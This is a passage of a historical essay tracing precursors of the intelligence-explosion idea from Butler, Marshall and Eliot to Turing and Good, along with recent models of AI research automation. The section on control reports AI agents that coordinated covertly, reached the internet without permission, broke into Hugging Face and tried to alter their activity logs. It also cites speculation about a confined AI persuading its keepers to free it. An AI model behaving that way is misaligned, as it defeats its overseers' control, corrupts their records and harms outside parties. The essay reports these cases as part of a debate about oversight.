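Some later readers have taken the 1863 letter literally. Muehlhauser lists it in his timeline as a warning that machine intelligence threatens humanity's existence, with a recommendation to give up machines. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* (2024) calls it possibly the first published argument for stopping technological progress to keep machines from dominating humanity. Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) had already described a similar fear. Victor Frankenstein stops making a mate for his creature because their children might become a "race of devils" that would endanger the human species.

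Butler denied that the argument was serious. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he regretted that some reviewers had taken the chapters on machines as ridicule of Darwin, whom he deeply admired. In May 1872 he wrote to Darwin that he had first developed the idea for fun, "without a particle of serious meaning", and had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler (no relation) defended Christianity through its resemblances to the order of nature. On this account, the comparison between machines and animals is a deliberate example of bad reasoning by analogy.

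The texts support him. The Erewhonian professor says he would lose all self-respect if he thought that any of his ancestors had not been human, although his own argument about consciousness assumes that some were not. Butler published both theories in July 1865, an expanded version of the machine kingdom in a London journal on the 1st and "Lucubratio Ebria" in Christchurch on the 29th.

*Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that opinions still differ on whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it. The chapter treats the speeches in *Erewhon* as representative of Butler's own thinking because he developed them from his earlier essays. This inference is weak, since those essays contradict each other and the novel keeps both positions. The novelist E. M. Forster thought that confusing the reader was Butler's method, and praised him for "muddling up the actual and the impossible".

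Butler did carry his idea of tools as limbs into serious work. The editor of *Canterbury Pieces* links "Lucubratio Ebria" to *Life and Habit* (1878), Butler's book on heredity. By then Butler was turning against Darwin. He had come to think that if tools are limbs that people design, living things might, in some sense, have designed their own limbs too.

Samuel Butler's argument in *Erewhon* may be a good one even though he made it as a joke, and Turing took its prediction of machine control seriously enough to cite it in 1951.

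### Who designs the machines?

Natural selection needs variation, selection and inheritance. In Butler's letter, usefulness to people has "played that part among machines which natural selection has performed" among animals and plants. Inventors supply the variations, and users select among them by buying one machine and neglecting another. Copying serves as inheritance, since a workshop that has made one good engine can make others like it. *Erewhon* adds that competition forces people to keep selecting.

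No machine in any of Butler's three texts designs another machine. The professor's theory of reproduction concerns manufacture, where machines stamp or cut parts to shapes that somebody has already chosen. People who improve steam engines think of the improvement first and then adjust the machines that make the parts. The "self-regulating" power that Butler mentions does not extend to design either. A steam engine's governor, for example, spins faster as the engine speeds up, which closes the valve that admits steam and keeps the speed steady.

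The professor says that human intellect will not keep pace with machines, but in his account people have to think of every improvement in them. Machines could still outdo people in strength, accuracy and endurance, and better tools would help inventors work faster, which is a form of feedback. But machines could not overtake people as inventors without the ability to invent, which Butler never shows them acquiring. In his scheme, people fall behind the machines they make, and may lose control of them, even though people remain the designers.

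The American author Wilford Hall denied that machines could produce anything more complex than themselves. He argued in 1891 that no inventor builds an ingenious machine and then expects it to "evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself". Hall was defending divine creation, and he reasoned that if machines have this limit, the first living things must have needed a creator. About fifty years later von Neumann showed in theory how a machine could build another more complex than itself.

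Machines that copy themselves without improving their design become more numerous but not more capable. If every machine made one copy of itself a year, one machine would become 1,024 in ten years and more than a million in twenty. This growth is exponential, like population growth in Malthus.

### Marshall's learning machine

Alfred Marshall, later one of the most influential economists in Britain, imagined a machine that people would not have to vary or select. He presented it around 1867 in "Ye Machine," a paper he read to a small discussion club when he was a young fellow of a Cambridge college. He was trying to find out how much of the mind a mechanism could explain. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes the paper in detail.

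Marshall's machine has sensors, moving parts and an indefinite number of internal wheels. When two wheels turn together, the machine connects them with a light band, and each repetition tightens the band until one wheel turns the other. In this way the machine learns to associate two things that occur together, and by a similar process it learns from the good or bad results of its own actions. Marshall then adds a second level of wheels, which he calls the Cerebrum, so that the machine can work through a series of future events before acting. He thinks such a machine could learn language, arithmetic, geometry and mechanics.

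Marshall also supposes that his machine makes others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, so natural selection would operate without a breeder. The theologian William Paley had earlier imagined a watch that makes other watches, but he used it to argue that such a watch would need an even more skilful designer.

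| | Animals | Butler's machines | Marshall's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new forms | Accidental variation | Human inventors | Accidental variation |
| What decides which survive | The struggle for life | Usefulness to people, and competition between them | Success in finding fuel |
| What makes the next generation | The parents | Other machines, with people operating them | The parent machine |
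| Can individuals learn? | Many can | No | Yes |

Marshall thought such machines might develop cooperation, sympathy and moral character. A very powerful one, with an enormous number of associations, might "discover laws that we have not yet attained to" and dig its own coal in places where nobody had heard of any.

Marshall thus had almost everything Good needed for his argument. His machine understands mechanics, builds other machines and may make discoveries beyond human reach. It could use its knowledge to build descendants better than itself, but Marshall apparently never says so. Instead, the descendants differ from their parents by accident, which is a slow way to improve a design. Nearly all random changes to a watch would ruin it and very few would improve it, while a good watchmaker might find an improvement in an afternoon.

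The paper could not have influenced anyone outside Marshall's circle before its publication in 1994. The club's members included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* traces its effects only to Marshall's own economics, in which he compared industries to living organisms. Marshall's paper also shows how hard it is to be sure who first had such ideas. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) acknowledge that they searched mainly in English and may have missed writers in other languages.

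### Eliot's unconscious heirs

The novelist George Eliot combined self-repair, reproduction and displacement in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a short chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Trost, a hopeful friend of the narrator, Theophrastus, assures him that machinery will soon do all the unpleasant work and free people for higher things. Theophrastus worries about people who are not fit for them. He has watched a machine in the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the light ones, and has heard of "a machine for drawing the right conclusion". The economist William Stanley Jevons had built one a decade earlier, a keyboard device that worked out what follows from given premises. Theophrastus supposes that someone will improve it into a machine that finds true premises as well.

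A machine that could find true premises would be more than a calculator. Drawing conclusions is like arithmetic, since the answer is already contained in what the user enters. Finding true premises requires learning about the world, which is most of what scientists do. The remark is only a passing joke, but it identifies the step between doing sums and having ideas, which the *Expounder* skipped in 1847.

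Trost replies that machines are extensions of the human organism, "limbs immeasurably more powerful", and that each new one takes human skill to build and run. Machines would therefore cease if we did. Theophrastus argues from Trost's own optimism that if machines need less and less attention as they improve, they may eventually need none. Each invention makes others easier to discover, and each does things that its inventor did not foresee. A machine might therefore come to find its own materials, repair its own wear and finally reproduce by splitting or budding, whether people intended this or not.

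Theophrastus says natural selection would then eliminate people. Most would already have grown "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" from having nothing to do. The clever would last longer, wearing themselves out trying to follow what the machines revealed, and then go out like a candle flame in sunlight. Butler's professor had expected people to survive as pets or livestock, because machines would always need them. Eliot's machines can feed and reproduce themselves, so they do not need people.

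Her account of displacement is therefore more complete than Butler's, but she says less about speed. Theophrastus speaks of seeing "a thousand years or so" ahead. Each invention helps the next only while people still do the inventing. Once the machines reproduce, natural selection takes over, as in Marshall's paper, and no machine deliberately designs a better one.

Eliot's main subject is consciousness. Butler's professor feared that machines would acquire it, and Renan's superior beings were to have more of it than we do, but Eliot's machines have none. Theophrastus imagines a parliament of machines in which one member discharges an electric current at another, with perfect logic and no ill will, and so adjusts the national finances. He suggests that consciousness may be "an idle parasite" on processes that would run just as well without it. Some scientists of the time, including T. H.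 Huxley, had argued that consciousness accompanies the workings of the body without affecting them. If they were right, evolution would not favor keeping it in our successors, and the earth might fill with beings that carry on discussions as complicated as ours with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

The conclusion depends on that premise. If consciousness is useful, for example in helping a creature deal with unfamiliar situations, then the machines would need either consciousness or another way to do the same work. Eliot leaves the question open, but she sees a consequence that none of the earlier writers had considered, which is that a world could contain more intelligence than ours and have nobody in it to benefit.

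Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* replies that she could have reached these ideas independently, since she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing on whether animals are machines. The chapter also allows that she may have been alluding to Butler on purpose. Trost's answer supports this second reading, because the defender of machines in *Erewhon* gives the same answer and also describes machines as limbs. Eliot's title refers to *The Coming Race* (1871), a novel by her friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton about a superior people living underground. When *Erewhon* first appeared anonymously, many readers took it for Bulwer-Lytton's sequel, and sales fell by 90 per cent once they learned who had written it.

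When Trost calls Theophrastus's conclusions absurd, Theophrastus says that they follow logically from the premises. Trost asks whose premises they are, and Theophrastus answers that they are flying about in the air like germs and that nobody really holds them.

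## How later arguments differ

By 1879, when Eliot's chapter appeared, each element of Good's argument was in print. The table compares the main older texts with his and gives the growth law each implies. Butler has two rows because he published two theories of machines.

| | Accumulation | Feedback | Self-improvement | Displacement | Implied growth law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turgot (1750–51) | Yes | Yes | No | Only between nations | φ above 0 |
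| Condorcet (1795) | Yes | Yes | Conjectured, through heredity | No | φ above 0, perhaps above 1 |
| Babbage (1832) | Yes | Yes | No | No | φ above 0 |
| Engels (1844) | Yes | Yes | No | No | φ = 1 |
| Thornton (1847) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, by machines | Yes, in ideas | None; stops when no defects remain |
| Butler, machines as rivals (1863, 1872) | Yes | No | No, people design them | Yes, over ages | φ = 0 is enough |
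| Butler, machines as limbs (1865) | Yes | Implied | Yes, if tools are part of the user | No | φ above 0 |
| Eliot (1879) | Yes | Yes, while people invent | By natural selection only | Yes, completely | φ above 0 at first, then unclear |
| Good (1965) | Taken for granted | Yes | Yes, by design | Yes | None stated; "explosion" suggests φ above 1 |

The older authors treated two subjects separately. Turgot, Condorcet, Babbage and Engels explained why knowledge speeds up its own growth, but none of them worried that people would fall behind their own creations. Thornton, Eliot and Butler (in his letter and novel) imagined people falling behind their machines, but gave no reason for growth to run away. Good combined the two subjects by describing machines that both make the discoveries and leave people behind, but he gave no exponent either. According to Ord, Ray Solomonoff was already writing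 equations in 1985 in which the labour of AI systems speeds up the improvement of computers, which is how φ can rise above 1.

### How long a round takes

In Condorcet's and Galton's accounts, a population improves, so each round of improvement lasts as long as children take to grow up. In Good's account, machines design other machines, so a round lasts only as long as it takes to design and build one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

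If ability squares in every generation, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and each generation takes 25 years, ability reaches 65,536 after a century and stays finite on every later date. If each generation instead adds only one point of ability, but the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and ability passes every finite level before they end.

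Breeding can at best resemble the squaring case. AI research has a shorter cycle than breeding, but that cycle also has a minimum length. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that developers can use better software in their research almost at once, but must wait years for factories to make better chips. Training a leading model can still take three months or more. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the cycle.

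People could still fall far behind under ordinary exponential growth. If each generation took three months and doubled ability on some scale, ability would grow 16-fold in a year and about a millionfold in five years.

### Adams and the year 1921

Unlike the writers discussed so far, the American historian Henry Adams worked out a date at which acceleration would end. His calculation appears in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909. After Henry's death, his brother Brooks published the essay in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*.

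Adams proposed that human thought passes through phases, with abrupt changes between them like those between ice, water and steam. In his scheme, a religious phase lasted until about 1600, a mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, and an electric phase followed. He thought that every natural force people learned to use strengthened nature's pull on the mind, which is a kind of feedback.

Henry Adams guessed that the average speed of each phase of history is the square of the one before. He applied the same rule to their lengths, so that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, so the religious phase before it must have lasted 300 × 300, or 90,000, years. The electric phase would last √300 years, which he rounded to seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of √17.5, or about four, years would then bring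 thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He added that if the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

This arithmetic cannot give a date, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Adams counted in years. The mechanical phase lasted 3,600 months, so if he had counted in months, the electric phase would have lasted 60 months and the ethereal phase about eight, and thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay. Counting in decades gives 1978.

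Repeated square roots approach one, so Adams's phases would never become shorter than a year. After the four-year phase would come phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and the series would continue without end. Adams got an end date by stopping at the ethereal phase, in which he thought the mind would have only itself to think about.

His one measurement supports Engels's simpler law of exponential growth. He estimated that the power available to society, in horsepower or any other physical unit, had doubled ten times during the nineteenth century, and doubling at equal intervals is exponential growth.

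Adams added the idea of a sharp break to the older accounts. In Turgot and Condorcet, progress speeds up without changing its nature. Adams thought the last phase might end in a long standstill, or in a transformation as great as water turning into vapour.

### Von Foerster and Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois named an exact day. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster's group assumed that people, because they communicate and cooperate, multiply faster the more of them there are. The best fit was

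N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the growth law, this gives φ very close to 2, so each doubling uses up about half of the time that remains. The year 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, a Friday and also von Foerster's 115th birthday. The statistical margin was five and a half years either way.

The curve's early forecasts, for the 1970s and 1980s, were closer than those of many demographers, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). As late as 1987, Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

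| | 1960 | 1975 | 1987 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (billions) | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 26.6 |
| Actual (billions) | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.9 |

Von Foerster's fit failed because people had fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents had more of them. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, and contraception and city life reduced the number further. IBTimes UK dates the break from the curve to about 1993 and puts today's birth rate at slightly under half that of 1960. Von Foerster's group had estimated that the birth rate would have to halve to stop the growth. The United Nations now expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

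The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* criticizes the model for leaving out finite resources, but this explains little, since famine did not slow the growth. More usefully, it points out that a doomsday around 2100 with a slightly different exponent also fits the data reasonably well, so a hyperbola can closely match a long record without determining the end date.

Population would have fallen behind the curve even if families had stayed large. By late 2006 the curve required population to grow by 5 per cent a year, and the highest birth rates recorded in any country are about five births per hundred people a year. By November 2025 it required population to double in six months, less time than a pregnancy takes. People cannot shorten their generation time to match, so by Ord's reasoning the hyperbola had to end.

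The long fit probably had a real mechanism behind it. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the population's growth rate over the last million years had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive. In Kremer's model, which uses Turgot's idea about gold in a mine, more people have more ideas, and better techniques feed more people. This loop broke when parents stopped having more children as they grew richer. A company has no similar motive to run fewer copies of its AI as the AI becomes more efficient, so this limit may not apply to an intelligence explosion.

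### Three meanings of "singularity"

Mathematicians call the point at which a formula such as von Foerster's goes to infinity a singularity. Stanisław Ulam applied the word to history in a 1958 memoir of John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam's account does not mention a machine that designs machines. Von Neumann was describing the acceleration that Condorcet had welcomed, ending in a sharp break like Adams's.

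Vernor Vinge argued that intelligence would cause the break. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks, from people closely linked to computers, or from biological improvement of the brain, which Galton had hoped for. He had earlier compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, because nobody can foresee what minds better than ours would do.

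In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people were using "singularity" for three conflicting claims. *Accelerating change* is the claim that technology advances along a smooth, usually exponential curve, so people can forecast it. *Event horizon* is Vinge's claim that the future becomes unpredictable once minds better than ours exist. *Intelligence explosion* is Good's claim that minds able to improve minds start a feedback loop. Someone who uses a smooth curve to predict the dates of future inventions cannot also hold that the future is unpredictable. And if a feedback loop starts when machines begin to improve themselves, the curve should bend at that point.

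Under this division, Turgot, Condorcet, Babbage and Engels wrote about accelerating change. Eliot described something like an event horizon when she imagined clever people wearing themselves out trying to follow what the machines revealed. Of the texts in the table that predate Good's, only Thornton's joke describes machines that improve themselves.

### The threshold

Yudkowsky compared Good's loop to a chain reaction in uranium. Suppose that 100 improvements to a machine each lead, on average, to 0.9 further improvements of the same size. The process dies out after a total of about 1,000 improvements. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings nearly 12,000, and the process never stops by itself. Good had suggested a similar threshold in his 1958 lecture, a "critical size" for a mechanical brain. Turgot, Condorcet, Babbage and Engels describe no such threshold, since their feedback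 works at every level of knowledge.

Recent models quantify the threshold. One of the clearest is in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They assume that AI systems can do all AI research and that the supply of computer chips stays fixed. As in the models Ord describes, doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of researchers, while ideas get harder to find. In one of Tadepalli's examples, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

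The balance depends on what economists call the returns to research, r, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill define in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). If doubling the research input doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. When r is ½, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before, but the automated workforce has only doubled, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The table starts from a doubling time of six months, Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace, and ignores duplicated work.

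| Months for each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | Ever slower |
| r = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Always 6 |
| r = 1.2 | 6 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | Infinitely many within about 4½ years |
| r = 1.9 | 6 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.2 | Infinitely many within about 2 years |

The lower two rows use the ends of the range of r that Ho and Whitfill found for three branches of AI research, according to Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill are more cautious about such numbers because, they argue, all the work on the question so far has relied on flawed data and models.

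The same calculation changes how to interpret the computer chip figures that Bloom and colleagues collected. With a fixed number of researchers, those figures gave φ of about 0.81, too low for Engels's law. But if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, the figures also imply that r is about 5. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and had multiplied as the chips improved, φ would have been about 1.8. Growth can therefore run away even as ideas get harder to find, provided that discoveries increase the number of researchers.

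Good argued that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better than people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that certainty. It shows that AI could automate all AI research without a lasting acceleration if ideas get harder to find quickly enough or something else runs short.

The most serious possible shortage is of computing power, which researchers need to test ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Babbage had considered a similar problem with coal and answered it by naming substitutes.

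These models also leave out gains in the intelligence of individual researchers, which Good thought essential. Ord points out that they measure the efficiency of AI, so they describe a "labour explosion" in which researchers become more numerous but individually no cleverer. This is closer to Turgot's mine than to Good's ever better designers. Ord regards such models as a lower bound, because a developer could also use the extra labour to make the systems more intelligent.

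### How far it could go

Condorcet could not say whether improvement had a limit, and Malthus insisted that it did. Most people who now model an intelligence explosion agree with Malthus in expecting growth to level off somewhere, but disagree with him about how near the limit is. Ord remarks that if capability levelled off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a hyperbola might fit its growth for a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability.

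### How much research AI already does

Earlier writers had no way to measure the feedback loops they described, whereas AI companies can measure parts of theirs. Chan and colleagues collect figures showing that at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

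The second figure is better evidence of a loop. Code is only one input to research, so a company can produce far more of it without making more discoveries. But AI systems have produced better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research, and an automated pipeline has written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. GPT-6, which OpenAI released in 2026, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

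Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close this comes to the threshold. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, an acceleration will last only if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since programming agents appeared, the gain has been about 9 per cent a point. It has been rising lately, and they do not rule out that it will pass 15 per cent soon.

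Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham's group for this, so the two papers count as one estimate. That estimate covers research as companies did it in 2026, with people still involved. It is compatible with an r above 1, because r describes what would happen after full automation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in AI progress on several measures, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. These models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the gain may be smaller outside mathematics and programming. One acceleration does not show that the growth rate will keep rising, as Saint-Pierre expected it to with his academies, because a new training method may raise it once and no further.

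### Whether people stay in control

Babbage and Engels did not ask whether people could control the growth of science, because in their accounts people were doing the science. Butler's professor did ask, but his machines never disobey anyone, and people lose control to them only through competition. Good worried instead that a machine cleverer than its owners might not be docile. Vinge thought that locking such a machine up would not work for long, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

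Self-improvement adds a further difficulty. Ord notes that a single AI system with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. In that case, people could no longer rely on the next generation of systems to correct the faults of the last, whereas Bacon and Condorcet had relied on later inquirers to correct earlier ones.

AI systems have now disobeyed people in practice. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI assigned cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 of its AI agents, each isolated from the others. The agents communicated through an improvised message board, reached the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The agents did not improve themselves, but similar behavior would make a self-improving system hard to supervise.

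Butler's professor wanted to destroy three centuries of machines and forbid any more. Chan and colleagues propose milder measures, including outside inspection of AI companies and limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. Competition is an obstacle to both remedies, as Butler saw, so Chan and colleagues also want tools that would let rival companies and countries check that the others were keeping to an agreement.

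### Has it begun?

Several leaders of technology companies said in 2026 that the singularity had arrived. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now in the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said more cautiously that humanity was in its "foothills".

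Altman also said that the transition was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. In Yudkowsky's terms this is accelerating change. No year on an exponential curve is special, so people in 1990 were as much "in" the singularity as people are now. This view is closer to that of Condorcet, whose loop between science and teaching has no threshold, than to that of Good, who expected a definite event, the building of the first ultraintelligent machine.

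Clark's statement is harder to classify because he co-wrote the September paper with Chan, which put the gains from automated research below the threshold for an intelligence explosion. He was therefore probably using "singularity" more loosely than Good used "explosion", to mean a period in which AI does a fast-growing share of the work of building AI.

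## How the history has been reconstructed

Later writers, mostly since the 1990s, identified the precedents for Good's argument, which Good himself did not present as part of a long tradition. They disagree about which precedents count because they were writing histories of different things. Some also wrote as if an early text that resembles a later one must have led to it, but resemblance alone doesn't establish influence.

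### Where each account begins

George Dyson, a historian of technology, took the title of *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) from Butler's letter, but he begins two centuries earlier with Thomas Hobbes, who opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man. Dyson wanted to show that intelligence can arise in a network of people and machines without anyone designing the whole. Hobbes's state is a much better precedent for that idea than for the idea of a machine that designs a better machine.

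The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) goes back furthest. Its subject is the wish to exceed human limits, so it starts with the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, the Mesopotamian poem about a king who tries to escape death. It includes Condorcet for his hopes of longer life, and reaches Good only in the twentieth century. Bostrom connects the two men through this shared wish, so he doesn't need to show that Good had read Condorcet.

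Muehlhauser starts his timeline with Butler in 1863 because he collected only ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, and he stops at 1993, when interest in the subject grew. This criterion excludes Condorcet, whose argument did not involve machines. Eliot meets it, since she imagined machines that outlast the human race, but the timeline goes straight from Butler to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in 1921. Muehlhauser calls the list incomplete. He also says that the ideas changed as they "passed from mind to mind", but the list cannot show this because it is ordered by date and does not record who had read whom.

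*Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve back to the mid-1600s, when philosophers had started to describe animals as machines. This raised the question of why other machines have no young. In an old anecdote, Queen Christina of Sweden points to a clock and tells Descartes to make sure it has offspring. Fontenelle made the same joke in 1683, writing that a dog machine and a bitch machine may produce a third little machine, whereas two watches can lie side by side all their lives without producing another watch.

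Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) is a history of the idea that humanity could die out. He argues that people could hardly fear extinction while they believed that nature fills every possible place, because the universe would then always contain rational beings somewhere. His account focuses on the eighteenth century, when that belief weakened. It helps explain when people began to fear displacement, but it is less relevant to why knowledge or intelligence might grow.

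Work from the past few years varies in the same way. Prasad uses a very wide definition and so goes back to Condorcet, while Moatti, writing in 2025 about transhumanism, goes back to Renan. Ord needed a mathematical model in 2026, so his early sources include Good and Solomonoff. Each choice is reasonable for its subject, but combining the lists suggests a line of descent that none of these writers has demonstrated.

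### Resemblance and transmission

Historians can sometimes follow an idea from one person to the next. Bullock's *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason* describes how Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables in France from 1792. De Prony had apparently read Adam Smith on the division of labour, and he split the work into levels. Five or six eminent mathematicians simplified the formulas, another group reduced them to additions and subtractions, and some eighty mostly unskilled people did the sums. The scheme strongly influenced Babbage, whose Difference Engine could take over the sums.

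Resemblance alone is little proof that one idea came from another. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks 1996) records that Good, aged nine and in bed with diphtheria, tried to work out the square root of 2 and ended by proving that no fraction equals it, unaware that Greek mathematicians had proved this some 2,500 years earlier. "Being anticipated by great men is now familiar to me," he said. He also recalled that Turing and the statistician George Barnard had each arrived at sequential analysis during the war, independently of Abraham Wald, who usually gets the credit.

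In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) imagined that machines might replace people and carry on a complex society. If they were not conscious, he wrote, the result would be a "zombie world", pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. Eliot had described almost exactly this world in 1879, but she was asking whether consciousness is any use to the creatures that have it, while Good was comparing the value of different societies. He thought a zombie world would have a value of zero, and preferred it to the many human societies where most people had lived in misery. There is no sign that he had her chapter in mind.

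In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the historian of political thought Quentin Skinner set out three conditions for proving that one author influenced another. Their doctrines must be genuinely similar, the later author must have had no other source for the doctrine, and it must be improbable that he thought of it himself. This is a severe test, and it is usually enough to show that the later author names the earlier text and uses something specific in it.

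Personal connections are much weaker evidence. Marshall's paper on his learning machine mentions Paley's watch, so he knew Paley's argument. *Babbage Meets Darwin* adds that Marshall married Paley's great-granddaughter, to show how closely the people in its story were connected. They married in 1877, about ten years after he wrote the paper.

### Butler, Turing and Good

Alan Turing is the best-documented link between Good and the nineteenth century. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. The paper's bibliography lists the three chapters of *Erewhon* that make up "The Book of the Machines", although it dates the novel to 1865 instead of 1872.

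Turing returned to Butler in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) expected that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He argued that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control eventually, as in *Erewhon*.

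Turing adopted Butler's conclusion but not his reasoning. The professor in Butler's *Erewhon* thinks people will lose control because they depend on machines and compete to improve them, even though people think of every improvement. In Turing's account, machines take over because they think better than we do. Turing therefore took from Butler the idea that machines will displace people, but he could not have taken the idea that machines will design their own improvements, because *Erewhon* doesn't contain it.

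Good knew Turing well. He told Banks that he arrived at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, on 27 May 1941 and worked in the section Turing headed. They discussed machine intelligence and automatic chess, and Good kept visiting Turing to play the board game Go after Turing had moved to other work. But Good left Manchester University before Turing came there, so they were not colleagues when Turing gave the radio talk. Two regular members of the programme's panel, Max Newman and Peter Hilton, had worked with Good in the war and could have told him about the talk. Turing's mother printed its text in her 1959 biography of her son, after Good had given his IBM lecture.

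Good could have learned of Butler without the talk. The first note of his 1962 essay cites Turing's 1950 paper, so he had probably seen that paper's bibliography, which lists "The Book of the Machines". These citations connect Butler to Good, but they show only that Good could have looked Butler up. When Banks asked about his career, Good said that two other things had provoked his 1965 paper: the Perceptron, an early learning machine he had evaluated for IBM, and a 1949 book on the brain by the psychologist Donald Hebb.

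Good more likely drew instead on another part of Turing's 1950 paper, which compares a mind to an atomic pile. If a pile is too small, a neutron that enters it causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea put to them, and that a few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too. Good's 1958 lecture uses the terms "critical size" and "explosion", which suggest the same comparison.

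Good knew Turing and used similar wording, so he probably borrowed from him, but the evidence doesn't meet Skinner's standard. Critical mass was a widely known idea in the 1950s. Muehlhauser quotes von Neumann using both "critical size" and "explosive" in 1949 lectures about machines that build more complex machines, although the lectures weren't printed until 1966. Turing's image also describes a single mind responding to ideas, not a machine building another. For that step, Good's notes cite only his own work. He traces the phrase "explosive development in science" to a book review he published in 1951, eight years before the date Muehlhauser gives for the argument, but that note concerns only the rapid growth of science.

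The notes to the 1962 essay cite nothing printed before 1950. The 1970 paper reviews the prehistory of computers, but not as a source for the explosion argument. In the 1965 paper, Good found it curious that people seldom made the point outside science fiction, so he evidently knew of stories that did. One candidate is John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), in which machines build more advanced successors, though nobody has shown that Good read it.

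Butler had other readers among scientists by then. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, refers to him in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The article appeared too late to influence Good's IBM lecture, but it could have influenced his best-known paper. A note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* dates that paper's first draft to April 1963, after talks in October 1962 and January 1963.

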